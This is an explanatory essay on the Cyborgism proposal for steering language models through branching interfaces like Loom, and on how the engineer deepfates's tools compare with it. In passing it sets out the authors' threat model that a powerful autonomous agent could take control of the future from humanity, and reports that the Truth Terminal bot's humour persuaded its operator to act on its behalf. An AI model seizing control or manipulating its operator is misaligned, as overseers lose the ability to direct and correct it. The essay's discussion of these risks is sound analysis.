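# deepfates and cyborgism: extending human thought with language models instead of automating it

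## Who deepfates is and what cyborgism means

Cyborgism is the idea that a person and a language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, can work as one system, with the person steering. Its best-known statement is *Cyborgism*, a proposal that Nicholas Kees and janus, a pseudonymous language model researcher, published on the forum LessWrong in February 2023. They wanted to speed up research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers or users intend, even when those systems are more capable than people.

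deepfates, also a pseudonym, is an AI engineer and writer who builds with language models and comments on the culture around them. deepfates is not an author of the proposal, but knows its world at first hand. In *Member of Technical Staff*, an entry on their personal site, deepfates recounts hosting a funeral for a retired language model together with janus.

### deepfates's work

deepfates (2024), in a GitHub profile that they opened that year and have evidently revised since, chooses the words "AI engineer, writer, and concept artist" and names two employers, one past and one present.

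From 2023 to 2025, deepfates was "hacker in residence" at Replicate, a company that lets programmers run open-source AI models on its computers and fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on one's own material. In *Hacker in Residence*, they describe the job as keeping the company weird. They organised eight events at its hackspace, ran its Twitter account and wrote its newsletter. In *Replicate Intelligence #1*, deepfates (2024) told subscribers that May, "They gave me the keys to the mailing list", and promised news of open-source projects instead of more about the big closed platforms. deepfates says the work doubled the company's growth rate. They also say *Scientific American* credited them with popularising "AI slop", the term for careless machine-made content, though they give most of that credit to "Simon", presumably the programmer Simon Willison. Cloudflare, which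 runs internet infrastructure, bought Replicate in November 2025.

deepfates joined Upward Spiral in 2025, and their site still listed the job as current in January 2026. TechCrunch's *The promise and warning of Truth Terminal* (2024) describes Upward Spiral as a decentralized AI alignment research lab. Its founder, Andy Ayrey, is best known for Truth Terminal, a bot whose posts on X inspired traders to create a cryptocurrency that was worth a great deal of money at its peak. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that alignment would have to include the whole ecosystem that produces training data, because the text people publish now shapes the character of later models. In line with this, deepfates builds interfaces for generating and selecting artificial training text and for training models to play particular characters. They distinguish their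 research from alignment work that aims at control, and call its subject "coevolution", meaning what happens as humans and AI change together.

Much of the rest of the public record is work deepfates has made, including 37 models and five datasets published on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Direct statements about cyborgism are much scarcer. *Deep Fates program ₅*, a spoof intelligence dossier on deepfates's own site, lists the Cyborgism Wiki among the places where the "entity" deepfates turns up, but the dossier is fiction and isn't evidence that deepfates endorses the 2023 proposal.

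### Base models, assistant models and agents

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A few hundred rounds of this make a page. In symbols, the probability that the model gives to a whole text of $n$ tokens is the product of its predictions along the way:

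$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Developers train the model on a huge amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model generates text by drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same opening can lead to quite different pages. Each new token also becomes part of the text used to predict the next one, so errors can lead to more errors. Kees and janus observe that when a model gets an answer wrong, the mistake is effectively evidence that this is a text with wrong answers in it.

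A model with only this training is a base model. To turn it into an assistant model, developers train it further on examples of helpful replies and reward it for answers that human raters prefer, until it reliably follows instructions and answers in a set character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hypothesize that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first training, and that the later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They survey a range of experimental evidence for this. People with very different stakes in the matter hold similar views. Ayrey calls the helpful assistant a role-play that companies have trained into "world simulators", and thinks it hides most of what the models can do. Kees and janus complained in 2023 that the extra training often narrows what a user can get out of a model. This narrowing suits most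 users, who want an answer and have no use for the other characters.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Developers usually make one by placing an assistant model inside a program that repeatedly carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a search or opening a file, and feeds the results back to it. So the same trained model can answer questions in one window and act as an agent in another.

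If a base model is given the question "How can we best stop global warming?", an example Kees and janus borrow from the blogger Scott Alexander, it continues the text as if the question were the first line of a document. The likely next line might be another question if the document looks like an exam paper, a byline if it looks like a newspaper column, or a rude reply if it looks like a forum thread. Kees and janus note that the best answers make up only a small fraction of the possible continuations. To get one, a user has to write an opening that such an answer would naturally follow, such as the title page and first paragraph of an expert report, and may have to try several times.

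An assistant model treats the same words as a request. It lists some measures, perhaps clean electricity and a price on carbon, compares them, and stops until the user writes again.

An agent given the question as a goal might look up emissions figures, settle on coal as the best target, write to a power company, and use the reply to decide what to try next. Its user could watch each step or come back a week later. With the base model, the user had to do nearly all the steering, and with the assistant model, the user still decided what to do with the answer, but with an agent, the user may choose only the goal.

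It can be hard to tell whether a real system is an agent. According to the BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), Ayrey connected Truth Terminal to a program that lets it open applications, browse the web and talk to other AIs, and it often posts dozens of times a day. That sounds like an agent, but Ayrey told Agnew that he selects among branches of the bot's text and follows the more novel ones, and he was not sure that the word "agent" fitted. The two accounts may describe different stages of the project, or a single system whose choices come partly from the model and partly from Ayrey. In the second case, it is more useful to ask who made which choices than whether the system is an agent.

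### Two meanings of cyborgism

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", in 1960. In *The “intellectual cyborg”*, Coyne (2025) traces the idea to the problem of keeping human bodies alive in space. Coyne counts even reading glasses among the supplements that can make someone a cyborg, and cites Donna Haraway's claim that in some sense everyone is one now.

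In its loose sense, cyborgism is similarly broad. It means blending one's daily work with language models, so anyone who drafts letters with a chatbot might qualify. Boucher (2024), in *on centaurs cyborgs in ai*, quotes a scheme meant to be more exact, which sorts heavy users of AI into two types. "Centaurs" keep a clear line between the tasks they do and the tasks they give to the machine, while "cyborgs" mix the two closely. Boucher is not sure about the scheme, and there is reason for doubt, because it considers how finely the work is mixed but not who is in charge of it. Under this definition, a writer who passes every sentence back and forth with a chatbot and accepts whatever comes back fully qualifies as a cyborg.

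Kees and janus would not count that writer as a cyborg. They use the word for a process in which a person operates a language model with specialised tools, has deep intuitions about how the model behaves, and can predict it to some extent, so that the tools extend the person's agency and do not replace it. They mainly mean a base model, which already excludes most people who use AI at work today. They also intend the cyborg specifically for alignment research. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand much of that research to automated assistants under human oversight, and Kees and janus offered their proposal as a less dangerous way to get useful work out of the models.

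They credit the word "cyborgism" to Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company where several people helped develop the idea. The credit can only apply to this use of the word, since it is also the name of an unrelated art movement that began in Britain in the mid-2000s and whose members implant new senses in their own bodies.

Cyborgism with a capital C means the 2023 proposal. The lowercase word is most useful if it means working with a language model so that it extends a person's thinking while the person keeps control of the direction. The condition about control comes from Kees and janus, and the loose sense of the word lacks it. Someone can practice cyborgism in this lowercase sense with an assistant model, and for purposes unrelated to alignment.

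### Augmentation and its older history

The hope behind cyborgism goes back to the early days of computing. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that when he tracked his own working hours, about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, and that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred before then. Two years later, in "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined his subject as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted to improve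 the whole system, made up of a person and the language, artifacts and methods that person has been trained to use. To show how much the artifacts matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and asked people to write with it. He gave training as much weight as equipment, and so do Kees and janus, who want to teach researchers a feel for the model as well as build them better tools.

People still use Engelbart's word "augmentation". It means using AI to make a person more capable at a task that the person still directs. *How To Become A Centaur*, an essay on human-machine partnerships, calls it "intelligence augmentation", or IA, and describes it as AI's "forgotten cousin". The opposite is full automation, which means handing a whole task to an AI system, with people at most setting the goal and checking the result.

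Licklider could divide work between people and machines fairly confidently in 1960 because computers could not yet offer hypotheses. Language models can, and they can also write drafts, propose the next experiment and judge the results, so people can now choose whether to hand over the tasks he reserved for them. Blodgett (2026), writing from inside the software industry in *The Reverse Centaur*, enjoys giving tedious programming chores to an AI tool while remaining "the head of the centaur", but has also met advocates of the reverse arrangement, in which autonomous agents produce the work and the human serves the machine. Gwern, in *guardian angel*, imagines a working day in 2030 and wonders whether it will consist of opening a coding agent and "mindlessly pressing Enter for a few hours", which would keep a person formally in the loop, approving every step.

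Making real choices is also not enough for an arrangement to count as augmentation. Ayrey picked the branches of Truth Terminal's text, but by his own account the bot's humour still persuaded him to act on its behalf. Whether an arrangement counts as augmentation therefore depends on what the person keeps and what the machine takes over.

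## How the Cyborgism proposal divides the work between person and model

Kees and janus want the model to supply text, knowledge and surprises, and the person to supply every preference about where the work should go. They reach this division by objecting to the more obvious plan of building automated research assistants.

### The objection to automated assistants

Kees and janus expect a powerful autonomous agent to take control of the long-term future away from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. Their goal in *Cyborgism* is to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before that happens, without making it happen sooner. They argue that people who hope to automate research tend to keep the existing human process and put GPT where a human had been, much as the builders of the first cars took a horse-drawn carriage and put an engine where the horse had been.

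Kees and janus use "GPT" to mean the base models of early 2023, which made poor colleagues for four reasons. The models had no goal of their own, so their text wandered where a person would have corrected course. They couldn't keep long documents coherent, partly because they could take in only a limited amount of text at a time and partly because their errors compounded. They were poorly grounded in reality. For instance, they had little evidence of today's date unless the user typed it in. They also weren't robust, meaning their output varied too much between attempts to be reliable.

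An engineer who wants an automated researcher will try to fix a language model's failure to hold a goal, keep to it through months of work, understand its circumstances and perform reliably. Kees and janus think that fixing all four would produce a dangerous agent, even if its builders wanted help with alignment. They also expect the benefit to be brief, because the assistant is useful only for narrow tasks until these problems are fixed, and by the time it is good enough to transform research it is probably close to being an existential threat.

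Kees and janus argue that building something short of a full agent would still require the research they object to. Scott Alexander's taxonomy, which they borrow, includes a "genie", which carries out an order and then waits, and an "oracle", which answers a question and then waits. In their view, a genie needs all the skills of an agent and differs mainly in the waiting. A good oracle has to try to answer correctly, break hard questions into parts, keep track of present facts and avoid mistakes, so building one fills the same four gaps. They leave open whether a finished oracle would be safe to use.

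This is a much better argument against building assistants than against using them. If OpenAI is going to fix the bugs anyway, an alignment researcher who pays for the result adds little to the danger. Kees and janus partly concede this in a footnote, where they say models with more goal-directed training will probably remain useful.

### Simulators and the person who steers them

The alternative depends on janus's description of a base model as a simulator. A simulator repeatedly predicts how a system's state will develop and updates it, as a base model does with the document so far. The document may contain a scheming villain or an earnest safety researcher, but the process that generates them doesn't share their goals. According to Kees and janus, such a model will never deliberately give a worse prediction to steer the text. They compare prompting it to rolling a ball over uneven ground.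 The ball's motion follows strict laws, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to guess where it will end up.

On this view, each of the model's four deficits is useful. The model has no fixed goal, so a small change to the opening can produce quite different text, and the user can pursue any line of thought. Its memory is short, so the user can delete the context and begin again, which a person who has been stuck on a problem for a month can't do with their own memory. The user can also save a context that worked and return to it later. Because the model isn't tied to one situation, it can play many roles and reason from false or impossible premises.

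High variance in a model's answers is bad for a mass-market product, whose makers have to worry about the worst ones. It helps a researcher who reads ten attempts and keeps one, because it makes the best attempt better, but only if the researcher can recognise which attempt that is. Kees and janus say that alignment research often lacks contact with reality, and in such a field it is easy to mistake an interesting paragraph for a correct one.

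"Cyborgism" proposes that researchers leave simulators as they are and provide the missing agency themselves, like assistants who keep an erratic genius on task. The result is a cyborg, in the paper's sense, only if "the human is the only one steering"; being the most powerful part of the system isn't enough. An automated assistant has its own preferences, which may be hidden in the network and may influence the work without the user noticing.

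Commenters on the post disputed this claim. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control of the cyborg they have become part of. Another reader, who liked the proposal, thought the claim about steering was false without qualification, because some of the steering also happens within the text the model writes, where characters can appear to pursue goals. The post partly concedes this, warning of human-in-the-loop systems in which the human is not the source of agency and listing a formal account of agency among the things still to be worked out. It therefore described the property that separates a cyborg from an ordinary user, but there was not yet a way to test for it.

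### Loom as a procedure

An ordinary text generator shows its user one continuation at a time. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on Gwern's website, points out that this continuation is one branch of a wide tree of possible texts, and that the player can't see the others. Loom, the tool that Kees and janus offer as their prototype, displays the tree.

Suppose a researcher wants objections to a new safety test. They write the opening of an imaginary review by a sceptical expert and ask Loom for four continuations. One restates the opening, one turns to gossip about funding, one is competent but dull, and in the last the expert asks what would happen if the model had seen the test before. The researcher chooses the last, deletes the gossip, sharpens a sentence, and asks for four more continuations from that point. If the review becomes repetitive three paragraphs later,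 they can return to any earlier fork and try another branch.

The public code page for socketteer's *loom* lists commands for each of these operations. A user can generate any number of "children" from a passage, merge a passage with its parent, move it to another part of the tree, or save an edited version beside the original. The user can also swap a single token for another that the model considered. According to Kees and janus, working this way lets the user correct the text as it grows and, after seeing many samples from the same starting point, begin to develop a feel for what the model will do.

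Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, give the fullest account of the idea behind such an interface. They call a language model a "multiverse generator", by analogy with the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the world. The model's branches can differ because events unfold differently from the same situation, or because the text leaves the situation itself unclear. If a story hasn't settled whether the hero's mentor is good or evil, some branches will make the mentor good and others evil. A writer who reads several branches may therefore discover an ambiguity in their own text.

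It also matters where the tree forks. Sometimes a model gives more than 99 percent of the probability to one token, and forcing a fork there produces nonsense. Reynolds and McDonell suggest taking different tokens at each point until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, so that the text branches only where the model isn't nearly certain of the next token.

Reynolds and McDonell tested their interface on five people, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of fiction with GPT-3. Three reported a sense of creative freedom they hadn't previously imagined. That is encouraging, but these were early users writing stories, with no comparison group, so the test provides little evidence about whether the interface helps with research. Reynolds and McDonell also found, perhaps more usefully, that when the interface made it easy to generate text but hard to change it, users became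 passive and relied almost entirely on what the model produced. Giving users a tree of options therefore doesn't guarantee that they do much of the thinking. In response, Reynolds and McDonell worked on easier editing, floating notes and ways to join branches by hand.

### How much control selection gives

A simple calculation shows what a user gains by choosing along the way. It is only an illustration, and neither Kees nor janus offers it. Suppose Loom produces 4 continuations at each of 5 steps, and the user picks one each time. The user reads 20 passages, and their choices pick out one of $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible paths. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options, so the selection carries at most

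$$\log_2(4^5) = 5 \times \log_2 4 = 10 \text{ bits.}$$

Someone who can only accept or reject one finished text supplies at most 1 bit, but has also read much less. A fairer comparison is with someone who reads the same 20 passages as four complete drafts, each five passages long, and chooses the best. That one choice among four supplies 2 bits. Choosing at each passage instead gives up to five times as much control for the same amount of reading.

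Offering a longer menu gives the user control less efficiently than offering more rounds of choices. Choosing among 100 continuations gives about 6.6 bits but requires reading 100 passages, while three or four rounds with four options each give about as much and require reading only 12 to 16.

These figures are upper limits, and the actual values drop quickly as the options become more alike. Scott Alexander's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives an example from the GPT-3 era. When janus asked an older version of the model for a random number, it gave varied answers, some of them failures. At the same randomness setting, a version trained on human feedback almost always answered 63, so a user offered four of its answers would usually have nothing to choose between. *Generative AI mode collapse*, also on Gwern's website, describes this loss of variety as a side effect of training on human preferences.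 Kees and janus complained about this narrowing, which matters here because their method needs continuations that differ.

Ten bits is also not much information. It is enough to pick one word from a list of 1,024, and five passages contain hundreds of words. Kreminski (2025), in *Endless Forms Most Similar*, estimates that a person who writes 1,500 words unaided makes at least roughly 1,500 decisions. When someone turns a short prompt into a story of that length, the tool makes most of those decisions, so the author's intent determines little of the story. Kreminski accepts that a user can contribute much more through many rounds of regenerating and adjusting, although the finished work may not show it. Editing matters a lot because a sentence typed into the tree can carry more information than several rounds of choosing.

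This calculation measures how far the person's choices could determine which text comes out, not how good the text is. A user who picks branches at random still selects one path in 1,024, and a user with excellent taste may find all four continuations bad. Accepting a single brilliant draft might produce a better result.

### What janus reported about their own practice

In an appendix to the post, janus describes how they came to work this way. They discovered GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and were soon spending hours a day with it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to use the model. They soon dropped the game's format and let the model write, retrying, cutting or editing whatever spoiled the text. The first answer was usually far below the model's best, so janus built a web program that ran many copies of the game in parallel and displayed up to a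 dozen continuations at once. They say the writing then improved so much that they almost believed someone had upgraded the model.

In one story, a character began to talk about a "Loom of Time", and janus steered another character into asking about it. A later branch contained an operating manual for the device. When janus gained direct access to GPT-3, they built Loom. They knew their selections had shaped the manual, but what they got out "seemed so much more than I put in". This would be expected if a few bits of information from a person's choices direct a model that supplies everything else.

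By early 2023, janus's largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300. They usually generated a handful of continuations, occasionally more than 100, and rarely went further than a paragraph before choosing again. They often wrote perhaps half a sentence or a single word themselves, and steered the text mostly by choosing among continuations. They used the method to explore new concepts, draft forum posts from outlines, argue with simulated alignment researchers and generate imaginary comment sections for their drafts. It became a running joke that when a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT had already generated it for janus days or months earlier.

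janus writes that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak, the research was too hard, and they had used it intensively for only about six months. The benefits they claim are mostly indirect. They say they understood by 2020 why it helps to have a model write out its reasoning, two years before this was widely recognised, and that long exposure gave them the idea of simulators. They expected the skill to carry over to stronger models, and thought cyborgs would make the best human overseers because they would notice when a model did something strange.

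This is one person's account of a method they invented and wanted others to adopt. It can establish that this way of working is possible and that at least one person found it absorbing, but we can't tell from it how much of the insight came from Loom, from hundreds of hours of attention, or from janus being unusually suited to the work. janus mentions that other heavy users of GPT-3 also learned early about written-out reasoning, which suggests that the hours mattered at least as much as Loom. janus's admission about direct usefulness is the most credible part, because it goes against their own case.

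The sample texts are even harder to judge. Alexander quotes a story in which Harry Potter seems close to realising that a language model is writing him, and cheerfully calls it a "rigged demo". janus chose the branches and then a favourite among the results, and Alexander quoted the best parts of that. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a discussion on LessWrong, warns that people share interesting transcripts and not dull ones, and includes an estimate that selection can make one good sample in a hundred look like an unbroken run of good ones. By the same estimate, clumsy prompting can make good samples almost disappear, so a newcomer who gets poor results from an evening with Loom hasn't refuted janus.

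One commenter who had worked in a similar way described losing the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned about lost sleep and spirals of negative thinking. janus replied that they had felt the same merging and had designed interfaces to encourage it. They added that seeing several continuations side by side made them less emotionally affected by any one of them, because it showed how arbitrary each was. This is a point in favour of the tree, but encouraging a state of mind in which users may lose track of which thoughts are their own is awkward for a proposal about control.

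### How the authors thought it could fail

Kees and janus acknowledge that cyborgism might not work. They call much of the evidence anecdotal and worry about spending years on tools that nobody needs. To guard against this, they aim to keep feedback loops short, stay close to the people who use the tools, and change direction when something isn't helping.

Commenters put a number on this worry with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a machine takes over a share $p$ of some work and does it instantly, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most

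$$S = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Delegating half the work can at best double the speed, and delegating 90 percent can at best multiply it by ten. The delegated share, $p$, can't get very close to 1 for a cyborg, because a person reads and chooses at every step. One commenter would have been very surprised by even a 50 percent improvement in the rate of research. The formula only covers speeding up existing tasks, and the post partly answers the objection by placing its main hope in kinds of thinking that people can't do at all without the model, though this hope has the least evidence behind it.

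A more insidious danger is that the project could slide into building agents. Kees and janus give the example of a missile. Its designer can improve the shape and the launcher, but unpredictable wind limits its accuracy until they add an onboard computer to correct the course, and then the missile does some of the aiming. Most ways of making AI more useful also make it more like an agent in this way. A skilled cyborg also leaves behind a record of good decisions, and it will always be tempting to train a model on that record so the human no longer has to make them. Loom stores which continuation an expert preferred at every fork in the tree, and assistant training uses this kind of data. janus's own list of promising next steps includes collecting human feedback and training on it.

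To guard against this, "Cyborgism" recommends choosing projects in which the trade-off between usefulness and agency is easy to see, and staying constantly vigilant. It suggests watching for sentences in which the AI is the one "doing things", such as OpenAI's statement that AI systems can take over more and more alignment work. These habits are sensible, but they depend on the judgement of people who also want the tool to succeed.

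"Cyborgism" treats dual use as its most serious concern and calls it "the weakest link", because whatever helps alignment researchers think may also help capabilities researchers, who work to make AI more powerful. It suggests that a tool for exploring ideas in prose might favour alignment, since in early 2023 alignment research was wordy and philosophical, while capabilities research relied on experiments, mathematics and quick trial and error. But it acknowledges that good alignment research might eventually look much more like capabilities research. It adds that if capabilities researchers had come so far without much understanding of intelligence, better thinking might help them a great deal.

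Kees and janus would begin with soft barriers, such as avoiding public demonstrations and not releasing tools that work straight out of the box. If those failed, they would keep the code private and restrict access, and if the risk still seemed too great, they would abandon a line of work or shut the project down. They expect these barriers to weaken as the methods improve, because AI companies would want to copy a tool that made alignment researchers much faster. They could respond to the other two dangers by changing their own work, but this one also depends on what other people do.

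The barriers were already low when they wrote. A version of Loom was public, though it was old and hard to use. When a reader of the post asked for a video demonstration, someone replied with one and explained that the newer versions were proprietary or not publicly accessible. It would be harder to keep the interface secret now. *First Cloth* (2026) records the first text made with coloom, a similar branching tool. Anthropic's model Claude built coloom's backend in a day from a plan that a programmer had drawn up with another Claude model.

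## What deepfates has said and built, compared with the proposal

deepfates has built a loom of their own, called textile, and anyone may copy it. It is the best evidence of where they stand in relation to Kees and janus, because there is no known essay or talk by deepfates about cyborgism, or about augmentation in general. They also post on X and may well have discussed the subject there. Their other tools, a remark about "slop" and a few sentences about alignment research fill in some of the rest.

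### A loom that can run by itself

deepfates writes on the public code page for the tool *textile*, "Language models don't give you one answer." Most chat windows hide this by showing a single thread. deepfates also thinks that a conversation with an AI is a record of reasoning that develops its own character, and that chat programs treat these records as disposable. textile therefore keeps every branch, and the user can export the whole tree or only the current path through it.

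The user types an opening and picks a model from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. The screen looks like a GameBoy. Pressing Enter on a fresh passage produces three continuations. The left and right arrows move between alternatives, up and down move along the branch, and Backspace lets the user rewrite the current passage. The user decides how the text opens, which branch to follow, what to change and when to stop. The model supplies nearly all the words.

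The length setting also affects how much control the user has. A continuation can be a word (at most 12 tokens), a sentence (120), a paragraph (400) or a page (900). To get 900 tokens of finished text at the page setting, a user reads three pages and chooses one, which supplies at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information. At the sentence setting they need at least eight rounds, so they can supply up to $8 \times 1.6 \approx 13$ bits for about the same amount of reading. Most sentences end well before 120 tokens, so the real gap would usually be wider. A user who chooses pages for convenience gives up most of their influence over the text, even though they still select every continuation themselves.

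textile has an automatic mode too. In "auto-loom", the model generates branches, judges which one to continue from, and generates more. The user can ask for one, two or three rounds, or for an "infinite" run, which stops after 25. If each round offers three branches, a full run selects one path out of

$$3^{25} \approx 847 \text{ billion,}$$

which takes about 40 bits, and the person supplies none of them after starting the run. At the page setting the result could reach 22,500 tokens, the length of a very long short story. deepfates invites the user to "Watch a story write itself".

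This is a small version of the slide toward automation that Kees and janus feared when they compared their project to a missile that acquires an onboard computer. The person's job in a loom is to choose, and auto-loom gives that job to the model. The stakes are very low, since the model can only add text to a story and the user can go back to any fork and overrule it. Still, one interface now offers both augmentation and something close to full automation, and deepfates doesn't recommend one over the other.

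### Search, video and imitation

memery, which deepfates wrote in the summer of 2021, divides the work much more simply. The user has a folder with thousands of pictures and can't remember what they called the one they want. They type a description, or supply a similar image, or both, and the program returns a ranked list of files. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that a picture and a fitting description end up close together in the same mathematical space. memery uses CLIP to place every picture in that space, places the query there too, and looks for the nearest pictures. In the example that deepfates, in *memery*, gives, a search of 82 images for "dad joke" took about four seconds.

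The person still has to know what they are looking for and recognise it in the list. deepfates remarks that humans do this "amazingly well", but that on computers they had to scroll through thumbnails "like an archivist of old". memery does the kind of looking up that Licklider wanted machines to do. It is much less like what Cyborgism proposes, because CLIP contributes no new ideas for the person to steer. deepfates does not present memery as part of any theory, and wrote it for their own needs and to learn a style of programming.

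The fine-tuned models do generate text and video. On Hugging Face, deepfates lists one text model, berduck, and many versions of Hunyuan, a Chinese text-to-video model, with names such as hunyuan-twin-peaks and hunyuan-blade-runner. To make one of these video models, someone collects footage in the style they want and trains the original model on it a little further. A user then types a description and gets a clip in that style. According to *Hacker in Residence*, deepfates curated the data, trained the models and built a website for comparing the results, which looked like Netflix.

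Much of the steering here happens when someone picks the training footage, which settles what the clips will look like. The user then decides what happens in them and which ones to keep. Kees and janus concentrate on choices a person makes while the model generates text, but a person can also shape a model's output by choosing what to train it on. That takes more work, and it affects everything the model produces afterwards.

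*building your clone from tweets* reproduces an X post offering a similar script that applies the idea to people, turning someone's Twitter archive into data for training a language model on their personality. The name on the post is "web weaver", but it replies to a person who had asked deepfates how to make "a clone of myself like yours", so deepfates is probably the author. That person wanted to set up a conversation between their older and younger selves. A clone used that way might help its owner think, but the script is equally suitable for making one that posts in its owner's name while they sleep.

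The strangest of these experiments is "You are the assistant now", which deepfates describes in *Member of Technical Staff*. They took a set of ChatGPT conversations, swapped the labels that mark who is the user and who is the assistant, and fine-tuned Llama 8B, a fairly small open model, on the result. If $u_k$ is the user's $k$-th message and $a_k$ is the reply, ordinary chat training teaches a model to estimate

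$$P(a_k \mid u_1,a_1,\dots,u_k),$$

the probability of a reply given everything before it. The swapped data teach it to estimate

$$P(u_k \mid u_1,a_1,\dots,u_{k-1},a_{k-1})$$

instead, which is the probability of what a human would type next. When $k=1$ there is no earlier message to go on, so the model also learns how people begin conversations. It can therefore message first, and it does, "demanding things of you". Microsoft Research later released UserLM-8b, which it trained on users' turns in a similar way. Such a model can stand in for users when developers test an assistant. With deepfates's version, though, the human gets the requests and has to decide whether to be helpful. That reverses the usual roles for fun, and it would be a mistake to read it as advice about who ought to be in charge.

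### The remark about slop

deepfates's most widely repeated comment on AI writing dates from May 2024. According to Scientific American, a post of theirs on X popularised "slop" as "the term for unwanted AI generated content", though people had been using the word for AI output since at least 2022. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025.

The post's definition of slop depends on whether anyone wants the content, not on whether a person guided the model, so it doesn't support cyborgism. If a reader enjoyed a story that auto-loom wrote alone, the story would not be slop to that reader. Text that someone assembled branch by branch over a weekend could still be slop to everyone who received it by email. The post shows that deepfates had noticed how much unwelcome material people were making with AI and thought "slop" was the right name for it. Deepfates doesn't say in the post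 whether a person should supervise generation, and the existence of auto-loom suggests that deepfates has no objection to letting a model write a story unsupervised.

### Where deepfates and the proposal meet

Kees and janus want cyborgs for the sake of alignment. In *Member of Technical Staff*, deepfates contrasts their own study of coevolution with alignment research devoted to control and to "locking in human preferences and values". "Locking in" sounds like a criticism, but deepfates doesn't develop it into an argument or mention Kees and janus. On their GitHub profile, though, deepfates describes their job as research on "human-AI alignment". The code page for textile describes it as a "choose-your-own-adventure story game" and doesn't mention alignment.

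The two aims are in tension. In the proposal, preferences come only from the human, and the model provides material to choose from. But if humans and AI change together, some of the preferences a person brings to the loom next year will have come from the text they read there this year. They might choose every branch themselves and still end up wanting what the model made attractive. Kees and janus define steering by who has the preferences at the time, so they could reply that this person is in control, just as someone who reads a lot of novels is. That seems right for small changes, but it is less reassuring for someone who spends hours a day with a model, as janus did. The proposal has no way to distinguish the two cases, and deepfates's term "coevolution" names the process without setting a limit on how much change is acceptable.

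The only evidence of deepfates's view on who should steer is the work, and it is mixed. memery leaves all the judgement to the person. textile lets either the person or the model choose, and the swapped-label model takes the initiative in the conversation. If deepfates believed, like Kees and janus, that only the human should steer, auto-loom would be an odd feature to include. But deepfates may think the question doesn't matter much for stories, and could still hold strict views about research.

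deepfates's position on base versus assistant models also has to be inferred. Kees and janus mainly want base models, and they want developers to leave those models unchanged. deepfates lists Llama, DeepSeek, Gemini, Claude, GPT-4 and Mistral for textile, most of which people normally use as assistants, and doesn't advise which kind to choose. textile's case for branching is that the model could have gone "a thousand different ways", but assistant training often reduces that variety, so its three branches may be nearly identical. The fine-tuned models also depart from the proposal, because deepfates made them by deliberately narrowing a general model to one style.

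deepfates's work also suggests that they are comfortable with agents, at least modest ones. *Hacker in Residence* mentions an event about operating agents that drew more than 200 people. It also describes mcp-replicate, a program that deepfates wrote so that AI assistants could use Replicate's models. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting a language model to outside tools, so an assistant with this program could order a picture or a video clip without its user opening another website. Replicate later released an official version. Some allowance is needed here, because deepfates's job was to promote a company that sold access to AI models. More importantly, the disagreement over agents turns on whether a powerful one would take control away from humanity, and there is no known statement by deepfates on that. Someone who shared the fear could still consider a tool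 for ordering pictures harmless.

In practice, deepfates differs most clearly from the proposal in how they release their tools. Kees and janus wanted soft barriers around theirs, and stricter ones if those failed. deepfates releases textile under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it, and asks people to help improve memery. textile requires a password or access token when run as a public service, but this presumably protects the operator's OpenRouter account, since anyone can still download the code. deepfates doesn't give any argument about dual use to explain the decision. They might have considered the danger and dismissed it, or never thought it relevant to a story game.

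By then the soft barriers had already failed in at least one case. In March 2024, deepfates organised an event where Karan Malhotra of Nous Research, a group that develops open models, demonstrated WorldSim. WorldSim gets a language model to simulate worlds that the user explores by typing commands. Malhotra used CLooI, a loom that janus had made. A film of the demonstration drew more than 800,000 views, according to *Hacker in Residence*, and deepfates promoted it as "alpha leaked to Twitter", alpha being slang for valuable information that few people have. This was almost exactly the kind of publicity that Kees and janus had wanted to avoid a year earlier, but we can't tell from this whether janus had changed their mind about secrecy.

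### janus and the treatment of models

In 2023 janus presented language models mainly as something to think with, and by 2025 janus was also publicly mourning one. Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July that year, and on 2 August deepfates, janus and a group called Anima Labs held a funeral for it in a San Francisco warehouse. deepfates had announced a "funeral party and necromantic resurrection ritual" on X, in a post quoted by Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Sonnet AI* (2025). About 200 people came, including staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a eulogist who strongly expressed the idea of coevolution, saying that "maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet".

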